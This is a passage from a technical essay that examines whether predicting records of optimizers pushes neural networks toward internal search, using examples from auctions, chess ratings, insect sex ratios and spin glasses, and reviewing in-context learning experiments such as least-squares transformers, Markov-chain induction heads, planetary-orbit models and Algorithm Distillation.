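$$E[\text{price}] = \frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Both rules give 0.6 for four bidders, or £600 for the desk. The average price is the same even though only the bidders in the sealed auction had to reason about each other.

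This is a case of the *revenue equivalence theorem*. Klemperer (1999), in *Auction Theory*, traces it from special cases that the economist William Vickrey worked out in 1961 to general proofs twenty years later. The theorem covers any auction in which the bidder with the highest value always wins and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing, including auctions in which the losers also pay their bids. But it assumes a fixed number of bidders who are indifferent to risk and whose values come independently from the same distribution. If the bidders dislike risk, Klemperer explains, they bid higher in first-price auctions, to be surer of winning, but bid the same in second-price ones, so the two averages differ.

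Log loss depends on the whole distribution of prices, which the bidders' strategy affects even when all the assumptions hold. With four bidders, the standard deviation of the price is 0.2 in the second-price auction and about 0.12 in the first-price auction, where no price can exceed 0.75. A predictor that used the second-price distribution to forecast first-price sales would lose about 0.68 bits more per sale than one that used the correct distribution. It could avoid this loss by tallying past prices for each type of sale, without having to work out any bids.

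Similarly, if risk aversion raises the average price in first-price auctions by £30, a predictor can learn the £30 increase without learning anything about risk aversion.

### A chess match

Chess federations rate players on a scale devised by Arpad Elo. The regulations of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), include a table that converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score. For a lead of 198 to 206 points the stronger player's expected score is 0.76. A common formula for the rating difference $D$ gives the same figure at 200:

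$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Using it doesn't require simulating any moves. The score counts a draw as half a win, so 0.76 could mean 76% wins and no draws, or 52% wins and 48% draws. To predict whether a game ends in a win, draw or loss, a predictor also needs one more statistic, the rate at which players of this standard draw.

FIDE calculates the ratings with a small estimation procedure. After a game, it multiplies the difference between the actual and expected score by a coefficient, which is 20 for most established players below 2400, and adds the result to the player's rating. A player rated 2000 gains 4.8 points by beating one rated 1800, and would lose 15.2 by losing. A newspaper that prints the ratings beside the names gives the predictor these estimates, but if it prints only a table of past results, the predictor has to estimate the players' strengths itself. This is inner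 estimation again, and it isn't obviously a different sort of task from estimating the cooling rate of tea.

Predicting the moves is harder than predicting the winner. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only look for the best move they can find, and would make the same guess whichever of the two was playing. Yet the weak player can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport with a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up, and would know it even if the journey had started somewhere else. The passenger only needs to know that the friend wants to get there and can drive.

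So the outcome record is easy and the behaviour record is hard, and a rough calculation shows how much more the behaviour record rewards. If there were no draws, a predictor that gave the favourite 76% would average about 0.8 bits per result, which saves 0.2 bits compared with tossing a coin. Now take the moves. A typical position in the middle of a game offers about 30 legal moves, and treating them as equally likely costs 4.9 bits. A predictor that could always narrow the choice to three equally likely candidates would pay 1.6. Over a game of 40 moves by each side, it would save about 266 bits. Much of that saving would come from habits that take no search, such as recapturing a piece or following a well-known opening. But if even a tenth of it required looking ahead, the moves would reward search more than a hundred times as much as the result rewards knowing the ratings. (Whether chess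 networks do look ahead is a question for the experiments.)

Yudkowsky treats a predictable end with unpredictable steps as the mark of an optimization process. The comments under *Belief in Intelligence* give good reasons to doubt this test. A pinball's path off the bumpers is nearly impossible to calculate, but everyone knows it will finish in the hole at the bottom, so gravity would seem to count as an optimizer. One reply is that you can work out that the ball reaches the bottom from the odds of each bounce, but you couldn't tell who wins a chess game from the odds of each of Kasparov's moves unless you also knew what he was trying to do.

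I think that reply overstates the difference.

Someone who knew the probability of every move in every position could estimate Kasparov's chance of winning by simulating thousands of games and counting his wins. Knowing what Kasparov wants makes the simulation unnecessary, much as knowing which way is down makes it unnecessary to trace a ball's path.

### The sex ratio of an insect

Most animals produce about as many sons as daughters, and Ronald Fisher explained why. If males are scarce, a son has more offspring on average than a daughter, so parents who tend to have sons have more grandchildren and the tendency spreads. The advantage disappears as the numbers approach equality. Hamilton (1967) noticed that the argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population, which they don't in many small insects and mites.

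In Hamilton's model, exactly $n$ mated females, the *foundresses*, lay their eggs on each host, such as a fly pupa. The offspring mate only with others from the same host, and the mated daughters then fly off to find new hosts. The model also assumes that females settle on hosts at random, mate once, and produce broods of equal size.

Suppose that one mother's brood has a fraction $x$ of sons and that $X$ is the fraction of males on the host as a whole. Each son then mates with $(1-X)/X$ females on average. If a mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons inseminate, it comes, per offspring, to

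$$W = (1 - x) + x\,\frac{1 - X}{X}$$

Start with two foundresses per host and equal numbers of sons and daughters everywhere. Every mother scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A mutant mother with only a quarter sons shares her host with an ordinary one, so 37.5% of the young there are male and each male gets 1.67 mates. She scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.67, or 1.17, and her genes spread. Once every mother has a quarter sons, they all score 1.5. Now a mother who switches to half sons scores 1.33, and one who switches to a tenth scores 1.37. In general the ratio that no other can beat is

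$$x^* = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

The predicted proportion of sons is 0.25 for two foundresses, 0.375 for four, and close to one half for large numbers. With a single foundress it is zero, which Hamilton takes to mean just enough sons to fertilize their sisters. A forecaster needs only the number of foundresses to predict the ratio, even though natural selection may have needed many generations to reach it.

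Hamilton cites counts of bark beetles that fit the general pattern. In a species whose young mate before they disperse, 21 of 196 beetles were male, compared with 26 of 58 in a species whose young disperse before mating. He describes the formula as approximate. *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (Taylor and Bulmer, 1980) gives a more careful derivation of the equilibrium. In species like wasps, where males hatch from unfertilized eggs, inbreeding lowers the predicted proportion of males for two foundresses to about 0.21.

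The forecast from "natural selection maximizes success" also depends on whose success is maximized. The figure of 0.25 assumes that the mother's genes set the ratio. If a gene on the father's Y chromosome set it instead, Hamilton's result for two foundresses would be 0.5, because that gene passes only to sons. If a gene on his X chromosome set it, the result would be about 0.07.

A deeper objection is that selection may not reach an optimum. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticized biologists' "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent". Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake when they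 divide an organism into traits and invent a purpose for each. Ancestry and the way bodies develop limit which variants arise for selection to act on. When a trait turns out not to be optimal, biologists can always call it a compromise between competing demands, so no observation counts against the method.

Hamilton's formula is less exposed to this than most. It gives a number in advance, and a wasp mother can easily adjust her sex ratio because she determines each egg's sex by fertilizing it or not. But in three of the species in his table, the males have wings and the females don't, even though males that never leave the host have little use for wings. Hamilton saw "no simple explanation of this anomaly". A predictor would do better on those species by memorizing a field guide than by assuming optimal traits.

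### Optimizers without a shortcut

Each of the four forecasts needs only a formula and perhaps a fitted constant. They don't show that optimizers in general are this easy to predict, because textbooks use these examples for their neat answers.

Suppose the auctioneer sells a desk, a chair and a lamp together and accepts bids on combinations, as governments have done when selling radio frequencies. The bids are:

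| Lots | Bid |
|---|---|
| Desk and chair | £510 |
| Chair and lamp | £500 |
| Desk and lamp | £480 |
| Desk | £250 |
| Chair | £260 |
| Lamp | £230 |

The auctioneer wants the set of compatible bids with the highest total. Taking the largest bid first sells the desk and chair for £510 and then the lamp for £230, a total of £740. The best choice is to reject the £510 bid and sell the chair and lamp together for £500 and the desk alone for £250, a total of £750.

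Anyone can check all the combinations of three lots, but 30 bids have about a billion subsets. Michael Rothkopf, Aleksandar Pekeč and Ronald Harstad showed in *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions* (1998) that the general problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly would also give quick methods for thousands of other hard problems. Computer scientists generally believe no such method exists. Rothkopf and his colleagues also found kinds of bid that keep the problem easy. For example, if the lots lie in a row and every bid covers neighbouring lots, a short calculation finds the best allocation.

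A record that listed the bids and then the winners would therefore reward search, unlike "Sold for £640". How much it would do so depends on what the predictor has to fill in, because the crude rule of taking the largest bid first came within £10 of the right total but named the wrong winners.

Strategic behavior can also be hard to capture in a formula. The sealed auction for the desk had a simple solution because the bidders were all alike. Suppose instead that there are two bidders, one whose value could be anything from 0 to 1 and one whose value both know to be 0.8. If the second bidder always made the same bid, the first could bid slightly more and win whenever that was worthwhile. So the second bidder has to randomize, and in equilibrium its bids range from 0.4 to 0.64. Even in this small example, working out how often to make each bid takes calculus.

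Both solutions are *Nash equilibria*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one. But Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the known general methods may need exponentially many steps to find it. Other researchers extended the result to games with only two players.

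The result is at least as much a reason to doubt that predicting players in such games takes enormous computation as a reason to believe it. If no practical method finds the equilibrium, the players probably haven't found it either, and the record shows whatever they did instead. The computer scientist Kamal Jain made the same point about markets: if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. A predictor never has to be better at the game than the people in the record, but it may still have to match the computation they did. A firm that ran computers overnight to choose its bids did more computation than a network can do in the few layers it has for each token.

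### Inert matter without a shortcut

Physics has its own hard problems. A *spin glass* is a magnetic material in which each atom's magnetism, or *spin*, can point up or down. Some pairs of neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways, in no regular pattern. With $s_i = \pm 1$ for each spin and $J_{ij}$ for the preference of each pair, the energy is

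$$E = -\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where the sum counts each neighbouring pair once. Three mutual neighbours that all prefer to be opposite can't all have their way, since two of them must match. In a large sample these conflicts overlap, and fixing one creates others. Francisco Barahona showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Ising Spin Glass Models* (1982) that finding the arrangement with the lowest energy, the *ground state*, is NP-hard for a three-dimensional lattice. For a flat lattice with no external magnetic field, an efficient method exists. A hundred spins have about 10³⁰ arrangements.

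This is a less clear counterexample to the claim than it first appears. A lump of inert metal seems to set a predictor the same kind of problem as the combinatorial auction, but the metal may not solve that problem. Scott Aaronson tested a similar idea with soap films in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). A film stretched between pegs pulls itself shorter, so some people had suggested that it could find the shortest network connecting them, which is another NP-hard problem. Aaronson dipped glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water and found that the film sometimes settled into a longer network. A cooled spin glass can also stay for a very long time in an arrangement from which every small change raises the energy, even though an arrangement with much lower energy exists. One of the commenters on pinball made the same point with water, which never flows uphill a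 little to flow downhill a lot later.

A thermometer or magnetometer attached to a real spin glass therefore measures the state where the sample got stuck, not the ground state. Predicting its readings may take a lot of computation, but that computation simulates the spins from one moment to the next and never compares whole arrangements to find the one with the lowest energy. A predictor would be rewarded for search if it had to predict a table of true ground states. Such tables exist, but physicists usually produce them by running search programs, so the tables are records of an optimizing process even though they describe an inert material.

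This leaves a real difference between optimizers and inert matter, though a narrower one than the original claim suggests. When an optimizer does find the best of many options, a predictor without a shortcut has to find it too. When matter merely drifts downhill, the predictor can drift with it. (Proteins blur the line, since evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.)

### Traders who bid at random

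Some outcomes look like the work of careful optimizers but aren't. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder described markets they had built from computer programs that chose their offers at random. Each buyer had a private value for the goods, and each seller had a private cost. A trade took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. The programs had no memory and did not seek profit. In one version, they could name any price from 1 to 200. In another, the only added restriction was that no trader could make an offer that would lose money.

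With the restriction, the random traders captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as human traders did in the same markets. Prices also moved toward equilibrium, the level at which supply matches demand, during each trading period. Without the restriction, prices did not settle, and the traders captured less of the gains.

A buyer whose value is 180 bids anywhere from 1 to 180, and one whose value is 60 never bids more than 60. Buyers with the highest values therefore tend to make the highest bids and trade early. Sellers with the lowest costs also tend to trade early. The remaining buyers and sellers have values and costs close to the equilibrium price, so later trades have to happen near it.

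Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found a limit to this in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997). Average prices among random traders match the equilibrium price when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, but can be far from it otherwise, and then traders need at least a little ability to adapt to reach it. The random markets do contain some selection, because the ban on losses rules out some trades and the market's rules match the best bid with the best offer. But that selection consists of a few lines of rules, and none of the traders is working anything out.

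An equilibrium price in a trading report is thus poor evidence that the traders optimized, let alone that markets in general are efficient. If supply and demand determine the price whether the traders act cleverly or randomly, modeling their cleverness can't improve a predictor's forecast of the price much.

### Sorting the forecasts

The examples fall into four groups:

| | Cheap shortcut | No known cheap shortcut in general |
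|---|---|---|
| **Optimizing process** | Average auction price; result of a rated match; sex ratio under Hamilton's assumptions | Winners of a large combinatorial auction; equilibrium strategies in an arbitrary game; many of a strong player's moves |
| **Inert process** | Temperature of cooling tea; where a pinball ends up | Where a cooled spin glass gets stuck; a pinball's path off the bumpers |

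For the forecasts that have a shortcut that takes little compute, whether the process optimizes makes little difference. The predictor needs only arithmetic if the record includes the constants, and has to estimate them internally if it doesn't. Many records of optimizers, especially records of outcomes, therefore don't push a predictor toward search.

The kind of process matters when the predictor has no shortcut. A network that names the winners of a combinatorial auction has to compare allocations by their total price, which is modelled search, whereas one that follows a spin glass or a pinball needs a simulation. The claim is most plausible for records in which an optimizer solved a problem that has no shortcut and the text gives enough detail for the predictor to solve it too. If the text lists an auction's winners without the bids, the predictor can only guess.

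These forecasts don't establish what training produces. A network could keep improving its rules of thumb for chess moves and never develop a search. It could also use a search where a formula would do, if gradient descent happened to find the search first. To find out which happened, researchers have to train a network on records whose source they control and then examine its internal computation.

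## Experiments with records of inert systems

Made-up equations are the easiest source to control, since nothing in them can be pursuing a goal. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers, the network design behind most language models, on sequences that such equations produced. Each observation is a short list of numbers. A matrix turns an imaginary system's state at one moment into its state at the next, with a little random noise. For the coffee, the matrix would be a single number. The experiment's matrices rotate or reflect the state without shrinking it, so the system never settles down. The network was trained to predict each observation from the earlier ones by minimizing its squared error.

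In the first version of the task, the network receives the whole state. In the second, it receives only a few combinations of the state's components. In the third, a fixed nonlinear function distorts the state before the matrix acts on it. All three versions use a new matrix for every sequence, so a network can't do well by storing one matrix in its weights.

### Fitting a rule with attention

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that moves information along the sequence. At each position it measures how well the current item matches each earlier one, then adds up information from the earlier items in proportion to the match.

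The network needs pairs of consecutive observations to fit a rule $\Phi$ that turns one observation into the next, but each position starts with only its own observation. The first layer therefore copies the previous observation into each position. Later layers can use these pairs to reduce the total squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$.

Take the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.64, which contains the pairs (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.64). The error of a rule $\Phi$ is

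$$L(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - \Phi)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 - 0.8\,\Phi)^2$$

At $\Phi = 0$ its slope is −(0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.8) = −1.312. One gradient step with a step size of 0.5 moves $\Phi$ to 0.656. The least-squares answer is 1.312/1.64 = 0.8, so one step covers most of the distance, but the forecast is still poor, at 0.656 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42 instead of 0.512.

The network doesn't have to work out 0.656 as a separate quantity. The same forecast is

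$$0.5 \times \big[\,0.8 \times (1 \times 0.64) + 0.64 \times (0.8 \times 0.64)\,\big] \approx 0.42$$

Each product in round brackets measures the match between the latest observation and an earlier one, and the number in front of it is the observation that followed the earlier one. An attention layer computes exactly this kind of sum. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single layer can perform one gradient step this way for observations of any length. Their proof uses *linear attention*, which omits the *softmax*, the operation standard attention uses to turn match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

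More layers allow more steps. In the example, a second step gives 0.774 and a third 0.795. When each observation has many components, plain gradient descent can be slow, because a step small enough for one direction may be far too small for another. *Preconditioning* solves this by rescaling the problem first. In the example, this means using a step size of 1/1.64, which reaches 0.8 in one step. Von Oswald and colleagues also describe a deeper network whose layers gradually build up this rescaling and then take one step.

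### What training found

These constructions show only that suitable weights exist. With a single layer of linear attention, training produced weights with almost exactly the predicted pattern, and the layer's loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting rule. With six layers, the weights were still very regular, and a formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace the original 3,200 numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. But the formula was hard to interpret, so von Oswald and colleagues used probes instead.

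They also probed standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention. From the first layer's output at position 50, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but older observations much less well. When each observation covered only part of the state, the probe could also recover observations 48, 47 and 46. The theory predicts this, since several partial observations can together replace a full one. In later layers, probes recovered both the next observation and the rescaled input that preconditioning needs more accurately with each layer and with more context.

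The error curves may be the best evidence. As the context grew, the seven-layer network's error fell almost exactly as it does for seven layers of the theoretical construction, and a three-layer network's error matched that of three layers. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the construction to predict well, not to resemble the network.

The probes are weaker evidence. Any network that improves its forecast layer by layer will make the next observation steadily easier to read, whatever its method. The preconditioning probe is more specific, but it can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Von Oswald and colleagues tried one intervention, replacing individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. This made little difference except in the first layer, provided the observations had enough components. The later layers therefore behave as the theory requires, though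 linear attention can compute things other than gradient steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still lists as an open problem whether interpretability methods can certify that a model contains a particular algorithm of this kind.

If the reading is right, this is inner estimation, and records of inert processes alone produced it. It can't be modelled search, because the data contain no other optimizer to model.

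The trained networks could also apply this machinery to ordinary regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them series of inputs paired with answers, and their predictions improved with more examples, without retraining. They did worse than they could have because the first layer pairs every item with the one before it, so it pairs each answer with the next, unrelated input as well as each input with its answer. Training a single separator token to go between examples helped considerably. This is a mild version of the reuse in premise 4 of the argument for the claim, that a model with machinery for optimization can apply it elsewhere. But only the subject matter changed. The network was still fitting a rule to predict the next item, so the experiment gives no sign that the network had a goal of its own.

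### When the gradient-descent reading holds

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked whether training necessarily produces this algorithm. They analysed one layer of linear attention on noiseless sequences. In these sequences, each step multiplies each component of the state by its own fixed complex number of absolute value 1, which changes the component's phase but not its magnitude.

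They proved that training leads to exactly one step of gradient descent, starting from $\Phi = 0$, if the starting values meet a condition. Roughly, certain products of different components must average to zero. Independent draws from a single distribution centred on zero meet this condition if the distribution's moments are finite. The proof also assumes that the weights start in a convenient pattern, although simulations that started from random weights gave similar forecasts.

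The resulting algorithm can be remarkably bad. If the starting values follow a normal distribution, the forecasts average only a fifth of the correct value, however much context the layer gets. To see why, let $m$ be the size of a component. After a long context, one gradient step gives a forecast of $c\,m^2$ times the right answer, where $c$ is a step size that training has fixed in the weights. Training therefore chooses $c$ to minimize the average of $m^2(1 - c\,m^2)^2$, which gives

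$$c = \frac{E[m^4]}{E[m^6]}$$

For a standard normal distribution this is 3/15, or 1/5. Since $m^2$ averages 1, the forecasts are on average a fifth of the true value. A larger step would work better for the typical sequence but badly overshoot on the few with large values, which dominate the squared error. If every sequence instead starts with a single nonzero component of the same size, one step size works for all of them, and the forecasts converge to the true values.

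Zheng and colleagues also proved that when every sequence starts with all its components equal to 1, the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on the squared error. In simulations, it learned something closer to preconditioned gradient descent. The claim that transformers learn gradient descent is therefore too strong, even for a single linear layer on very simple data, but a layer that runs something like preconditioned gradient descent is still doing inner estimation.

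Later theory suggests that depth removes much of the difficulty. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) shows that linear transformers can approximate the least-squares estimate for noisy systems with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) shows that a single linear layer has a structural limitation on a related task. Both results are about which weights exist, so they can't show which weights training finds.

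Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, tested this by training a network on systems with eight components and an unknown constant push. Tea cooling in a room of unknown temperature is a one-component example. Their network repeatedly applies a single linear attention layer, together with a short filter that can mix neighbouring observations. Training started from weights that did no such mixing and arrived at the update rule for gradient descent on the squared forecasting error. With more repetitions, the network's estimates of how fast each system decays and oscillates became more accurate.

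This supports von Oswald and colleagues' reading, but the design made the result easier to reach, because a layer that runs repeatedly with access to the original data each time already has the form of an iterative solver. Other networks that Lai and colleagues describe have an optimizer built in, as does *MesaNet* (2025), which scales up a least-squares layer to language models with a billion parameters. Training determines what the optimizer fits in those networks, but programmers put it there, so its presence is not evidence about the effect of the data.

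### Variety without a goal

Suppose half of all cups keep 60% of their excess heat every ten minutes and the other half keep 90%. A network that stores a single number does best with 75%, and its next forecast for a cup 40 degrees above room temperature will be off by 6 degrees. A network that compares two earlier readings can tell which kind of cup it has and remove nearly all of that error. If every cup kept 75%, estimating the rate would not improve on the stored number. As in the toy model of task variety, the pressure to estimate comes from the difference between the cups, regardless of what produced the numbers.

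Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured how much variety it takes. They trained two-layer transformers on *Markov chains*, sequences in which the odds of the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain has ten symbols and its own randomly drawn table of odds. They varied the number of different chains in the training data.

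A network can handle such data in two ways. It can memorize the tables, work out from the context which chain it is seeing, and look up the odds. Or it can count how often each symbol has followed the current one. If the current symbol has appeared ten times before and a 7 followed four of those times, a 7 has about a 40% chance of coming next. Counting works on chains that were never in the training data.

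With fewer than about 94 chains the networks memorized, and with more they learned to count. At about 94, some networks memorized and others learned to count, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Up to roughly 7,000 chains, a network that had learned to count would eventually switch to memorizing with enough training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above 7,000 it would keep counting indefinitely.

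The lower threshold depends on how fast the network learns one method relative to the other. When the experimenters slowed the growth of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they told the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorization, the threshold rose about tenfold. The toy model's threshold depends only on the finished solutions, but in these experiments the solution that training reached first could prevent the other from developing.

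Counting is a very mild form of inner estimation. It finds the frequencies that best fit the context, but the network doesn't have to try out candidates. Memorization more plausibly involves selection, because the network has to pick the stored chain that fits the context. Gibson and colleagues used activation patching to confirm that it does. When they patched in the network's internal summary of one chain while it processed a sequence from another, it predicted with the first chain's probabilities. This is more direct evidence than the probes in the least-squares experiments provide.

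The counting circuit, known as an *induction head*, starts, like the least-squares circuit, by copying the previous item into each position. It then looks for earlier occurrences of the current symbol. This works well for ten symbols that keep recurring, but lists of many continuous numbers almost never repeat. Von Oswald and colleagues found that forecasts based on similar past observations got worse as the lists got longer, while least-squares forecasts barely did. The method of estimation therefore depends on the data. The effect of variety seems more general. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorizing to generalizing in networks trained on drawing balls from urns and on linear regression.

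These experiments show that inert records are enough to produce inner estimation. None of them compared inert sources with optimizing ones, so they can't show which pushes a predictor harder toward it.

### Planets without gravity

Premise 1 was that better prediction requires a better model of the processes behind the data. For planets, the process is gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens. Each solar system had one to ten planets orbiting a star with 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could predict positions the way a language model predicts words.

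It predicted them extremely well, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it further on small amounts of new data and examining how it generalized. A network that already represented masses, positions and velocities should quickly learn simple functions of them. This network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

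Next they trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so positions alone don't reveal the force. The experimenters allowed for this by rescaling the forces within each system in one test, and by revealing the force at two points of each test orbit in another. The predictions were still poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best described them. The true law is

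$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. In one sample of solar systems the program found $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance does not appear at all. In another it found $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Five samples gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. When the experimenters gave a simple method the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

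Vafa and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the predictions of one network, and a program that has to find a formula for poor predictions will probably find a different one each time. The evidence that the network failed to learn the force is stronger, because the experimenters repeated the test with a network trained only on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the resulting law was again wrong.

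They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten of its force values, without saying the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. Those models are now well over a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the bins were part of the problem. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, with nothing to indicate that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear prediction of a bin's position from its list explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. Without a good map of space, a network can hardly work out distances, let alone an inverse-square law.

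Liu and colleagues therefore fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't compound. They also used simpler data, with one planet and the same star every time. With a context of 100 positions, probes still recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit better (R² of about 0.998) than the Newtonian force (about 0.9). When they cut the context to two positions, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9).

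Two positions are enough for a Newtonian forecast because, over a short interval $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the acceleration $\mathbf{a}_t$ due to gravity. A network given only two positions has too little of the path to fit an ellipse reliably, so it needs the acceleration. A network given a hundred positions can fit the ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton explained the shape. The longer context also gave better forecasts, because noise in any single position mattered less. Liu and colleagues got Newtonian physics only by withholding earlier positions that made prediction easier.

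Their data also made Newton's approach easier. The star was the same every time, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied, so even a Newtonian network would have had to estimate it from the context. Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, but with a network designed around Newton's laws of motion.

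The network that finds ellipses appears to do inner estimation, since it has to get the dimensions of each orbit from its context. The probes don't show how it calculates them, and it might use a direct formula that involves nothing like a search. The network given two positions may not be estimating anything, because a fixed function of those positions is enough.

Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Training on prediction rewards modeling whatever regularity gives the best forecast from the available context, which may not be the mechanism that produced the data. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When a network reconstructed a board incorrectly, the incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one, and the network only had to predict legal moves. Orbits are unusually easy to predict without modeling the mechanism,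 because an ellipse summarizes a planet's whole future, while a weather model has nothing so simple to rely on.

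## Experiments with records of learning and search

A network that trains on planetary orbits or Markov chains can't learn to model an optimizer, because no optimizer helped produce the data. Two lines of research use data that an optimizer did help produce. In the first, networks predict the actions of a learning algorithm as it improves. In the second, a chess network predicts the result of a search through possible continuations of the game.

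### Predicting a learner

Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the logs of learners such as the one in the dark room, a method they call *Algorithm Distillation*. The loss is the log loss on the learner's next action, and the rewards are only inputs to the model. Predicting the next action correctly therefore lowers the loss even if that action was a mistake, while a high reward does not in itself lower it.

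The context has to cover several attempts because the improvement happens between them. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context's length, the model needed a context of two to four attempts to learn a nearly optimal method. The first signs of learning appeared at about the length of one attempt, probably because a context of that length still holds most of the previous attempt when a new one begins.

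To test the model, the experimenters freeze its weights and give it a new task and an empty context. The model's predicted action becomes the agent's real action, the result goes into the context, and the model predicts again.

The simplest task is a *bandit*, which offers ten slot-machine arms with unknown payouts and 100 pulls. The learner in the logs was an algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". A common version pulls whichever arm has the highest value of

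$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the total number of pulls and $n$ is the number of pulls of that arm. If arm A has paid 0.6 on average over ten pulls and arm B has paid 0.4 over two, the scores are 1.30 and 1.98. UCB pulls B, because two pulls are weak evidence that B is worse. To predict that pull, a network has to do something equivalent to scoring the arms and comparing the scores. This is modelled search, although the search is so small that it takes only a little arithmetic.

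In the training logs, the high-reward arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time. In one test, they were even-numbered 95% of the time. The transformer learned to find the high-reward arms in both cases, nearly as well as UCB. A network trained directly to collect reward, by a method called RL², did as well when the high-reward arms were mostly odd-numbered, but worse when they were mostly even-numbered. This is probably because UCB doesn't use the arms' numbering, so learning the odd-arm pattern helps a network collect reward but doesn't help it predict UCB. The transformer's better performance after the reversal is therefore some evidence that it was modelling the learner and not seeking reward itself.

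The results on harder tasks were similar. In the dark room, the transformer's final performance matched that of RL², which had trained for a billion steps. A version with an invisible key and an invisible door has 6,561 possible layouts, of which the logs covered fewer than 2,000. The transformer came close to the best possible score on layouts that were mostly absent from the logs. In the Watermaze, where the agent sees images of a three-dimensional pool and looks for a hidden platform, the transformer came within 13% of RL²'s performance.

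Laskin and colleagues also trained the same network on expert trajectories alone. On the bandits it beat random guessing only when the odd-numbered arms gave the reward, and on most of the other tasks it failed to explore. In another comparison, they gave both models part of a mediocre agent's log to start from. The model trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal, while the expert-trained model improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the agent in its context.

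The content of the learning histories affected how fast the model learned, as well as whether it learned. The source algorithm for the dark room ran 100 agents in parallel and pooled their experience, so the log of any one agent shows faster improvement than that agent could have achieved alone. The transformer learned at this faster pace. In a test with a single agent, the experimenters kept only every tenth attempt from the log, and the transformer again needed less experience than the source algorithm. This was possible because the source algorithm started each task from nothing, while the transformer had already been trained on thousands of logs from similar tasks. The transformer's speed of improvement depended on the speed in its training logs, as expected of a predictor. A reward-seeker would presumably improve as fast as it could whatever logs it had trained on.

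Nobody looked inside these networks, so the evidence covers only their behavior. Much of the trial and error happens outside the network. Each pass through the layers produces one action, the environment returns the result, and the context records both. A series of fairly simple predictions can add up to a search, as in chess analysis on paper.

### Improvement without a learner

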